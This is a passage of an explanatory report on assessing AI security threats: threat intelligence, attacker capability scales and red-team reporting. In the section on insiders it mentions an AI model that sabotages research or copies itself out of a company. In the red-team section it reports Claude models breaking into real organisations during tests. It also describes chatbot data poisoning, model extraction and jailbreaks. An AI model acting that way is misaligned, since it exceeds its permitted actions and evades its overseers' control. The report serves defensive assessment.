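The weakest step in the assessment is the cap on every likelihood, which assumes that hardly anyone would target a tool with low criticality under the AI Act. As *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* explains, the Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended use, in areas such as employment and law enforcement. This classification reflects the harm a system could do to the people it affects, but attackers care about what they can gain, which may be quite different.

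The study gives two reasons why someone might attack the assistant. First, workshop participants rated a loss of privacy so severely because journalists may give the tool unpublished investigations and confidential documents, which a government or company under investigation would presumably like to read. Second, the paper opens by quoting the EU's foreign policy chief, who calls information manipulation "one of the most cost-effective tools of modern hybrid warfare", and anyone who pays for disinformation has a motive to defeat a tool that detects it.

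Evidence from outside the study also counts against the assumption. Bouwman and colleagues examined reports from two leading threat-intelligence vendors from 2013 to 2018 and found that civil society, including charities and international organisations, was the third most frequently reported target, after government and finance. This is only indirect evidence about journalists, because media companies were a separate, smaller category. The ranking also depends partly on what the vendors chose to investigate. Still, the reports show that attackers target organisations with little money and no critical infrastructure.

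Some targeted attacks on the assistant would also be easier than its legal status suggests. It uses Llama models, which anyone can download. An attacker could develop a malicious input on their own copy and send it to the assistant, where it would almost certainly work too. Tsalapati and colleagues acknowledge this but estimate the threat's frequency at once every two years, because the attack takes skill and someone would have to choose to target the assistant.

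The assessors' low ratings could still be right. The assistant is new, and a spy who wants a journalist's notes may find it easier to break into the journalist's email. But that depends on what attackers want and which route is easiest, which the AI Act's categories don't show. The assessors also apply the cap inconsistently, since they give several deliberate attacks the highest rating on the scale. A better approach would be to ask who would benefit from each attack, then raise the ratings for targeted attacks by a step or two and see whether the priorities change.

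### Grading a piece of information

Suppose the shop's administrator reads on a security company's blog that a gang is poisoning the training data of retail chatbots. Intelligence agencies have long graded reports with the Admiralty system, which SANS recommends for information about cyber threats. The system uses a letter from A to F for the source's reliability, based on its record, and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the particular report. As pangearesearch explains in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, a grade of B2 means that the source has a strong record and the report fits with other information, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

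Separate grades are useful because good sources make mistakes and bad ones are sometimes right. Under the College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report*, UK police may call a source reliable only if it is competent and its past information has proved accurate, so honesty alone is not enough. By that standard, an excellent record on computer viruses doesn't by itself earn a company a high grade on machine learning.

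In practice, people find it hard to judge a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to judge information with various combinations of the two grades. People judged the same combination less consistently when one grade was high and the other low. Separate grades exist to handle these cases, so an assessor who writes A5 should add a sentence on why a reliable source has produced an improbable report.

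Confirmation has to come from an independent source. If three news sites repeat the security company's story, the administrator still has one source. Such repetition is common. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) tracked a group of more than 4,000 volunteers who shared cyber threat information during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that the group mostly collected what the security industry had already published.

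The Admiralty grades don't cover whether the report is relevant to the shop. *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Ali, Hwang and Lin, 2025) assesses relevance and freshness as well as accuracy and completeness. The poisoning story is highly relevant because the shop retrains its chatbot on customers' conversations. If it didn't, the same B2 report would hardly matter. The date of the observations also matters because threat information goes out of date.

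Finally, the administrator should say how confident she is in any likelihood she derives from the report. Mengesha and colleagues' scheme for estimating harm and exposure would also work here. The best estimates come from direct measurement, the next best from combining partial sources, and the weakest from experts who suggest a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. Most of the fact-checking assistant's ratings would probably count as expert estimates, and a few might not qualify. A reader can't tell which, because a rating of "once a year" looks the same in a table whether it comes from a log or a guess.

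### What threat feeds miss

Organisations can also subscribe to threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators such as the internet addresses and malicious files that attackers use. Their quality is easier to measure than a report's. *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn et al., 2019) compared a broad range of public and commercial feeds and found significant limitations in using them for their stated purpose.

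Bouwman and colleagues obtained rare access to two of the most expensive threat intelligence vendors, in a market where leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but their indicators for those groups overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average, depending on the type of indicator. The overlap would have been much higher if each vendor had a nearly complete picture. When both listed the same indicator, the slower vendor was more than a month behind on average, although only 44 indicators allowed this comparison.

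We can use overlap to get a rough idea of how much both vendors miss, in the way that ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Across all the topics in the study, over five months of 2018, the second vendor listed 13% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first listed 1.3% of the second's. The 44 shared indicators imply totals of about 340 and 3,400. If the vendors found indicators independently and every indicator was equally easy to find, the total number would be:

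340 × 3,400 ÷ 44 ≈ 26,000

Together, the two vendors would then have found about 14% of the total. The assumptions are certainly somewhat wrong. The calculation would overstate what the vendors missed if they watched different customers' networks, since their lists would overlap less, and understate it if they relied on the same tip-offs. But they would have to be looking in very different places for either to have a nearly complete list.

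Customers put little pressure on vendors to improve coverage. In 14 interviews with security professionals who used paid feeds, Bouwman and colleagues found that customers valued small, curated lists because they saved analysts time. They worried about false alarms and said little about attacks the feeds might miss.

Shared public data has different faults. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed about six million records from ten public sources. Only 4.1% were duplicates across providers, so anyone relying on a single source would miss most of the material. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of the data, and only 0.09% of indicators came with a rule that software could use to detect an attack. Of the records on attackers, 19% contained incorrect information about the attacker. These errors can include the wrong kind of information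 in a field, so the figure isn't the share of attacks blamed on the wrong people, but it is still a reason for caution when using such records to rate an attacker's capability.

Some sources report threats sooner than others. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that searches social media for early warnings. The system found 1,126 indicators that also appeared in six public feeds over 31 days, and it found 18.7% of them before the feeds did. Social media can therefore provide an earlier warning than public feeds, but it usually doesn't.

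These studies don't show whether a source tends to warn of real attacks. To find out, Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, took 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure and 12 vulnerabilities or sector warnings with no publicly reported attack within 180 days. They then checked which public sources had published something about each:

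| Source | Attacks covered (of 54) | Non-attacks covered (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Research by leading security vendors | 42 | 4 |
| US government alerts (US-CERT) | 15 | 0 |
| US National Vulnerability Database | 11 | 11 |

The vulnerability database did badly here because it lists weaknesses whether or not anyone exploits them. It is useful for deciding what to repair, but an assessor who treats each new entry as a threat will raise many false alarms. The government alerts produced no false alarms, but they were tested on only 12 non-attacks, so their actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%.

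Vendor research and government alerts together covered 92.6% of the attacks. That figure overstates the chance of being warned, because the researchers left out attacks for which they found no public signal on or before the day, and counted a source as covering an attack even if it published only afterwards. The median signal that appeared in time came 23 days before the attack, though people may not have read these signals.

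All of this research concerns conventional attacks. Lists of internet addresses are probably even less useful for the shop's chatbot, because someone can hold a fake conversation from any address. Descriptions of how attackers behave are likely to help more, but none of these studies measured how complete they are for AI systems.

### Why silence is weak evidence

The administrator may search every database and find no case of anyone poisoning a retail chatbot. This is weak evidence that no one has done it, because a case appears in a database only after six steps, which Mengesha and colleagues list. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, and record it. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition.

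A poisoning case could easily drop out at the second step. When customers start demanding refunds after eleven months, the shop's staff may assume the chatbot made a mistake, correct it, apologise and tell nobody. Even if 60% of cases got through each of the six steps, only about 5% (0.6⁶) would reach the database.

Now suppose the administrator thinks there is a 20% chance that people are poisoning chatbots like hers, and a 5% chance that a report would appear if they were. After finding no reports, she should revise her estimate to:

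(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 19%

Her estimate has barely changed. If 90% of such attacks led to a report, the same absence of reports would lower it to about 2%. The figures are invented, but they show that an absence of reports is stronger evidence when attacks are more likely to be noticed and reported. An absence of reports about chatbots being knocked offline would be more reassuring, because customers complain when a chatbot stops working.

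The recorded cases are a skewed sample. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard, and to miss slow or scattered harm, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where no journalist is covering it. Well-known companies also attract more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI has so many users and gets so much press attention that it would rank high even if its products were unusually safe.

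Trends are hard to read for the same reason. The number of reported incidents depends on how many people use AI, how often it causes harm and how much of that harm gets reported. If twice as many shops adopt chatbots, reports may double even if each chatbot is as safe as before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposing biases in the AIID: public interest in AI increases reporting, while familiarity makes individual incidents less newsworthy. The paper suggests that underreporting is by far the larger problem.

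A single news story can also change the figures dramatically. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Much of the increase probably came from a few entries that summarised the experiences of many users, including one based on a statement by OpenAI. The increase reflects what became public more than how quickly the problem grew.

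The shop can get better evidence by checking its own chatbot's conversations. If the administrator reads a random sample of 300 conversations from last month and finds no sign of poisoning, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that month's conversations were poisoned, provided she can recognise a fake. This may not rule out a few hundred fakes among tens of thousands of real conversations, but it is evidence about her own chatbot, and she can repeat the check before each retraining.

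## How is an attacker's capability rated?

Suppose the administrator's sample contains a dozen fake conversations, all steering the chatbot towards a one-year return period. She can delete them in a minute, but deciding how much to spend on keeping out the person or group behind them is harder, because that depends on what the attacker could do next. An assessor can rate this capability by profiling the attacker, estimating how much effort a particular attack takes, or placing the attacker in a broad class defined by staff, time and money.

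### Profiling the attacker

Investigators, such as forensic analysts, complete the trustSense questionnaire about attackers. They score an attacker's persistence, adaptability, technical expertise and resources, and these scores place the attacker in one of five classes: insufficient, basic, moderate, experienced, or sophisticated multi-sectoral expert.

Unlike the team forms, this questionnaire doesn't rely on people rating themselves, but investigators often have little evidence about the attacker. If the attacker reworded the fakes every time the administrator deleted a batch, the administrator could reasonably score the attacker as persistent and adaptable. She would still know almost nothing about the attacker's resources, because one patient fraudster and a well-funded gang could leave the same dozen conversations.

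Kioskli and colleagues included this questionnaire in their scripted test, with invented attackers at five levels of sophistication. Of the ten "very low" attackers, nine were rated insufficient and one basic. Of the ten "low" attackers, eight were rated basic and two moderate. All ten "moderate" attackers were rated moderate, all ten "high" attackers were rated experienced, and the "very high" attackers were put in the top class. Ratings thus rose with sophistication, and the three mismatches were each one class too high.

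As with the invented teams, this checks the arithmetic but not whether the classes match real attackers. The healthcare pilot doesn't help much either, because the attackers the tool rated as moderate came from simulated incidents. A more informative test would use old criminal cases. Investigators could fill in the questionnaire from the early evidence alone, then compare the result with what the trial revealed about the attackers' training, money and accomplices. If two investigators rated each case separately, the test would also show whether they agree.

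In *Estimating Attackers’ Profiles Results in More Realistic Vulnerability Severity Scores* (2022), Kioskli and Polemi argue that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10, would be more accurate if it accounted for the attacker's profile. This profile includes behavioural, social, technological and psychological traits. This is sensible because a flaw that only an expert can exploit matters less to an organisation that only amateurs attack.

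However, this is an argument about risk more than severity. Everyone who runs the same software has the same flaw, but they face different attackers. If one number covers both, two companies will give the same flaw different scores, and when a score changes, a reader can't tell whether the software or the attackers changed. CVSS already accounts for threats separately. *SecScore* (2024) explains that the CVSS base score is a technical measure that isn't suitable for judging risk on its own, and that a separate group of threat metrics adjusts it according to how mature the available exploits are. Checking whether working attack code exists is much easier than establishing the psychology of someone who might use it.

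Kioskli, Ramfos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing AI System Security*, extend profiling to people who attack AI systems. They draw on a model by the behavioural scientist B. J. Fogg, in which the likelihood of a behaviour is a product:

Behaviour = Motivation × Ability × Trigger

An expert attacker with no motive scores zero. The proposed profiles cover personality, social behaviour, technical awareness, motivation and triggers, such as noticing a weakness in a system. To fill in these profiles, the researchers suggest running exercises, interviewing potential attackers, and training models on the data to act as "digital clones" of attackers. They acknowledge that credible information about attackers' psychology is hard to get, partly because attacks on AI systems are hard to detect. The proposal has no results yet, and volunteers in an exercise may not behave like criminals.

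Profiles also tend to be skewed towards less capable attackers, because investigators can only profile attackers whom somebody noticed, and clumsy ones are easier to notice. An organisation that bases its defences on past profiles will therefore probably prepare for people less capable than those it missed.

### Measuring the effort an attack takes

An assessor can avoid this problem by asking what an attack would require of any attacker. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, calls this the *attack potential*. The developer states the attack potential the product should withstand, and an independent evaluator looks for attacks that require no more than that.

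The evaluator rates each attack on five factors. The standard's example table assigns these points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
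| Knowledge of the target | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds |

The total indicates how capable an attacker must be to carry out the attack. A total of up to 9 points requires only a "basic" attacker, 10 to 13 an "enhanced-basic" one, 14 to 19 a "moderate" one, and 20 to 24 a "high" one. A total of 25 or more is rated "beyond high".

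Suppose a rival retailer wants to copy the shop's chatbot by collecting 10,000 answers through the public chat window and training its own model to imitate them. This is a form of model extraction. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US research organisation RAND, cites a 2025 survey showing that attackers can systematically replicate what a model does by querying it.

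At first the shop neither limits nor monitors use of the chatbot. Later it limits visitors to 500 questions a day and watches for unusual traffic, so collecting the answers takes 20 days and the rival risks discovery. An evaluator might score the attack as follows:

| Factor | No limits | Limits and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 (up to a month) | 7 (up to two months) |
| Expertise | 3 (proficient) | 3 (proficient) |
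| Knowledge | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 4 (moderate) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| **Total** | **7 (basic)** | **14 (moderate)** |

The safeguards raise the requirement by two levels. But if the limit applies to each account and the rival can open 20 accounts, collection takes a day again and most of the benefit disappears. The table shows which safeguards matter and what would defeat them.

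The result also depends on the evaluator's judgement. In the first column, an evaluator could reasonably decide that training the copy takes an expert, which would add 3 points and move the attack from basic to enhanced-basic. The evaluator could also reasonably count rented AI chips as specialised equipment, which would raise the total to 14, the same as with the safeguards. The standard warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The factors also overlap, since an expert needs less time and better equipment can replace some expertise.

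The rating also depends on the attacker's goal. The rival only wants a chatbot that behaves similarly, which is far easier than recovering the model's exact weights (the numbers it learned in training). Researchers have recovered part of the weights of some OpenAI models through ordinary access, but the experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how plausible such attacks are. An evaluator should therefore give separate ratings for copying the behaviour and stealing the weights.

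This method helps evaluators by setting how widely they should search for known flaws. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators at the two lowest levels of vulnerability testing should know about flaws from sources such as security bulletins and mailing lists. At the three higher levels, they should also search conference papers and university theses. Much of the literature on attacking AI models is academic, so an evaluation at a low level could miss an attack described in a publicly available paper.

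The general method also combines the effort of inventing an attack with the effort of using it. The version for smart cards scores the two stages separately, according to a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that develops standards for secure devices. Separate scores would be useful for chatbots. An expert may need weeks to discover a phrase that makes a chatbot reveal other customers' orders, but once somebody posts it online, a layman can paste it in seconds. An evaluator who scored only the discovery would greatly overestimate the protection. GlobalPlatform also notes that attacks on connected devices matter more if they can be scaled up, though owners can usually patch the devices.

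### Classes of attacker

Points are convenient for one attack on one product. An AI company that wants to protect a model against thieves faces dozens of possible attacks, and it needs a description of the thieves that engineers, managers and governments can all use. RAND (2024) supplied one in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five classes of operational capacity (OC). Each class describes the most that an operation in it can draw on:

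| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
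| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest powers | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so a single attacker can appear in more than one. The most capable states can each run over 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Budgets rise unevenly between classes, growing tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5, so an assessor shouldn't treat OC4 as twice as dangerous as OC2.

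Each class has a matching security level (SL), defined by the attackers it should stop. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, an SL2 system most opportunistic professionals, an SL3 system crime syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading cyber powers. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. This wording is more cautious because no one can promise more against an attacker with a billion dollars and secret methods.

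To work out what each security level requires, the researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry. They identified 38 ways of stealing weights and scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They then assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level where the attack it prevents scored above 1 for the matching class of attacker. For example, eight attacks were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that only wants SL3 can leave out the defences against them.

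These scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, so they don't apply to a well-defended AI laboratory. They also assume that the most capable member of each class carries out the attack. Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. If each operation has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

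The 2024 scores may also be too low for states. Many national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States can also attack more cheaply than market prices suggest. An outsider might estimate that buying or developing a way to take over someone's browser costs $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it at little extra cost. The points method has a similar weakness, since its points for time and equipment can overstate what an attacker needs if it has already done the work.

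### When the secret fits into a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended these classes from weights to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They list 44 kinds of attack, of which 38 come from the earlier framework and six are new: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, learning secrets from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

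The researchers consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. Before the workshop, the participants rated how feasible each attack was and how well each safeguard worked. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They then compared attackers' capabilities with the strength of the safeguards and adjusted the security levels that seemed too weak or too strong.

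The experts answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point score. The score therefore partly measures how much the experts agreed. An attack that all 20 consider barely feasible could score higher than one that 12 consider easy and eight consider impossible. The group was also small for such a broad subject, and included three specialists in human intelligence (getting secrets from people) but only one in supply chain attacks and one in AI research.

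The participants rated human intelligence (getting secrets from people) as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, because an insight can be short enough to explain in a conversation. Participants said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or at a party. Researchers also like discussing their work and may not realise which details are secret. Several other kinds of attack, such as using exposed passwords or badly configured systems, also scored as feasible for every class because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

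A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes, so a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. At 10 kilobytes a second, one terabyte would take about three years, while a page of notes would take less than a second.

The attacker's class therefore matters much more to an assessor for some attacks than for others. Tampering with hardware before delivery was much harder for OC1 and OC2, so it helps to know whether the likely attackers are amateurs or a state. If the main worry is an employee who talks too much, knowing the class helps little, and the assessor learns more from the organisation's maturity, such as whether it trains its staff and limits who knows what.

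An attacker may also be able to steal something they can't use. A recipe for training a frontier model is of little direct use to an amateur without the necessary chips, data and engineers, though the amateur could still sell it to someone who has them.

### Planning for the strongest attackers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since used RAND's classes as a basis for detailed requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft's main example is a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage.

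The draft uses RAND's OC5 description as its threat model and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. For example, the most sensitive systems would be on a network with no outside connections, and the weights would stay in still more isolated areas with a physical limit on outgoing data. Two encryption devices from different suppliers would protect links between sites, so a state that had compromised one supplier couldn't read the traffic. The requirements are additions to NIST's standard catalogue of security controls, so organisations already using the catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

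A precise description of the attacker makes gaps easier to find. The draft points out that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, although an OC5 operation could well include one. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out people working for a foreign state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 is impossible without governments, because only they have the necessary powers and capabilities, including counterintelligence support. It adds that companies have too little incentive to pay for such protection, since much of the benefit goes to society. The argument for government involvement seems strong for staff vetting, because a company can't search intelligence files for a job applicant's contacts.

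Most organisations will never need SL5, but they still have to decide whom they are defending against. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it must put in writing a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers their protections should withstand. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, and take account of what the developer's models can do now and are likely to be able to do later. The developer must then put in place protections that meet the goal.

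The code doesn't require developers to use RAND's classes, so one company could promise to withstand "organised criminals" and another to withstand ten professionals with several months and $1 million. The second promise is far easier to test, because a red team can work with a similar budget.

### Why would anyone attack?

Intent is hard to rate under any of these methods. The Common Criteria treat motivation as part of attack potential in principle but leave it out of the five factors that evaluators score. The standard's reasons are that motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack, except at the extremes, and that the value of a target is subjective. Motivation also affects capability, because a determined attacker can learn new skills or hire help.

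RAND's feasibility scores include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the costs and risks. That makes sense for frontier weights, which many attackers want, but it means an assessor can't apply the scores unchanged to another system. A state willing to take considerable risks to steal a leading model's weights might take none to steal a shop's chatbot.

The shop's administrator can use the points method to identify attacks that need few resources, then ask who would gain from each. A rival retailer might want to copy the chatbot, and a dishonest customer might want a longer return period. Neither is likely to have OC4 resources, so she can reasonably concentrate on attacks that one or two competent people could carry out in a few weeks.

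### Insiders and hired skill

An insider is hard to place on any scale of capability because access can make up for a lack of skill and money. RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. The defences differ, though, so protections against a criminal gang may not stop a disgruntled engineer.

The points method shows how much access matters. Suppose somebody wants to insert fake conversations directly into the shop's training data. An outsider would need about a week (1 point), proficient skills (3), sensitive knowledge of how the shop stores its data (7) and access that is difficult to get (10). The total is 21, so the attack requires a "high" attacker. An employee who maintains the data already has the knowledge and the access, so only the first two factors count, and the total falls to 4, well within "basic".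 An evaluator who scores only the outsider will miss the easiest route.

Profiling could go wrong in the same way, because the employee might have modest technical expertise and no money, and so be placed in a low class despite being the most dangerous person on the list. The SL5 draft adds a less familiar kind of insider, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Many defences against states would also help against such a model, but the first draft contains no measures designed specifically for this threat.

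Attackers can also buy what they lack. RAND's 2024 report mentions a USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device and costs $180, well within an amateur's $1,000 budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The cheapest would use up an OC2 operation's entire budget, while a crime syndicate could buy several. AI tools can now also supply some of the skill an attacker needs.

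RAND's classes account fairly well for what attackers can buy because they include a budget, but profiles do so less reliably. A profile that combines expertise and resources might give a middling score to a wealthy fraudster with no technical ability, even though the fraudster could buy an expert's tools with a single payment. An assessor should therefore consider what attackers can obtain, including by buying it, as well as what they know.

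### What experts disagree about

All three methods depend on expert judgement, and the experts disagree most about the strongest attackers. In the RAND interviews, experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 could do than about what OC4 and OC5 could do. They also disagreed little about ordinary hacking, but a great deal about physical break-ins, supply chains, human intelligence and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a computer's electromagnetic emissions. Most experts reported substantial uncertainty about attacks specific to AI.

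The published scores don't show these differences. The researchers describe each score as a rough, rounded average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. They also discarded opinions that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't carry out an attack its members had already carried out. Rounding matters most near the threshold for including a safeguard. For example, an average of 1.4 for OC3 rounds to 1, so the defence can wait until SL4, but an average of 1.6 rounds to 2, which puts it in SL3. The researchers also adjusted the levels after further discussion with the experts.

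Disagreement can also reflect the experts' backgrounds. In the 2026 study, some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against electromagnetic leaks were necessary or worth the money, while most people from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence specialists may know of operations they can't discuss. They may also overestimate how far a state would go to learn a company's training methods, because they are used to protecting government secrets. An outside reader can't tell which explanation is right. If assessors published the spread of ratings and the raters' backgrounds, the reader would at least know to ask.

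## What do red-team results show, and what do they leave out?

RAND's experts could only estimate whether an attack would work, whereas a red team tries it. One success proves that a weakness exists. A failure is harder to interpret, because it depends on who tried, for how long and against what. It also depends on what the testers mean by "red teaming", which can refer to two quite different activities.

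### Probing a model and emulating an attacker

In *model probing*, testers send a model requests designed to draw out bad answers and count how often the requests succeed. For example, they might send the shop's chatbot 1,000 messages asking for other customers' addresses. Many probing attempts are *jailbreaks*, which try to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. In *adversary emulation*, testers take on a particular attacker's goal and resources and pursue that goal by the easiest route. To emulate a resentful former employee, they might ignore the chatbot and check whether the employee's old password still works.

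*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces adversary emulation to Prussian war games of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators acted as attackers to test classified systems.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams should adopt this tradition. It compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing the scope with the system's owner, scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. The two groups seem to have been testing different parts of the same systems, although papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since a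 new attack on a model is probably easier to publish than routine scanning.

A cyber red team starts with an explicit threat model, which sets out the likely attackers' goals, resources and usual methods. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to do the same, drawing on threat intelligence and the system's logs, and then to stick to that threat model. They also recommend written rules of engagement, in which the system's owner and the testers agree on what the testers may attack, how they will report weaknesses and what legal protection they have.

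Their main reason is that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or in the software around it. Components that are secure on their own can be vulnerable in combination, but good controls can also contain an unreliable model. If the shop's chatbot has no access to other customers' records, no message will make it reveal them, and a jailbreak that would be alarming elsewhere does little damage. Testing the model alone could therefore make the shop look safer or more dangerous than it is.

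Some researchers object that AI differs in kind from other software, and that borrowed rules would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing so fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ, attackers look for the easiest way to exploit both. This reply works well for theft and sabotage, but less well for harm without an attacker, such as bad advice to a distressed customer, where testers need to imitate a user instead of an adversary. Threat models based on known attackers also have the same gaps as the threat information behind them, so it makes sense to reserve some testing time for attacks that nobody has reported yet.

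Majumdar and colleagues want to widen red teaming further. They criticise AI companies for testing models only after building them, and propose red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, testers would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. For the shop, the most valuable question would have been whether a chatbot should retrain on conversations that nobody has checked. That question belongs to the design stage, and testers couldn't answer it by sending messages to the finished chatbot. But red teaming in this broad sense overlaps with most of risk management, and it doesn't produce a success rate that an assessor could use for comparison.

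### What a report has to state

"The red team found no serious problems" is almost useless without the conditions of the test. A useful report on the shop's chatbot would state at least the following:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Testers' skill | Two people, one with experience of attacking language models |
| Time | 60 hours over two weeks |
| Access | The public chat window and two test accounts, but no source code |
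| Configuration | The March version, with its content filter and a limit of 500 questions a day |
| Success criterion | The chatbot reveals any detail from another customer's record |
| Judge | A program flags suspicious answers and a person checks each one |

Readers of red-team results can easily overlook which configuration was tested. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations in three incidents during its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said the models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse. The tests therefore provide little evidence of what an ordinary user could get the public version to do. They are more relevant to what someone could do by stealing the weights and running the model without those safeguards.

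Results can vary between runs of the same test, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, recommend repeating the test to get a rough benchmark. They also say that test messages have to suit the application, so a banking chatbot needs questions about banking. They suggest calculating separate attack success rates for relevant and irrelevant messages before combining them. It would be better to leave the rates separate, because the combined rate can hide failures on relevant questions. If a shop's chatbot correctly deflects 900 questions about chemistry but reveals an address in 50 of 100 questions about orders, the combined rate is only 5%, although the rate for questions about orders is 50%.

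A success criterion that looks precise can still measure the wrong thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests that earlier researchers had written as violations of AI companies' policies. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak, but the requests included harmless ones, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. The high success rates therefore partly reflected how often models answered harmless questions.

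### When the judge makes mistakes

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so another AI model often decides which attacks succeeded. This judge can miss real successes and count harmless answers as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the two kinds of error combine:

Measured rate = (share of real successes detected × true rate) + (share of failures miscounted × (1 − true rate))

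In one example, attacks on two systems succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured success rates average 46% for one system and 60% for the other, entirely because the judge makes different errors on each. These rates would arise if the judge recognized 76% of successful attacks on the first system and counted 16% of failed ones as successes, but recognized 90% and miscounted 30% on the second.

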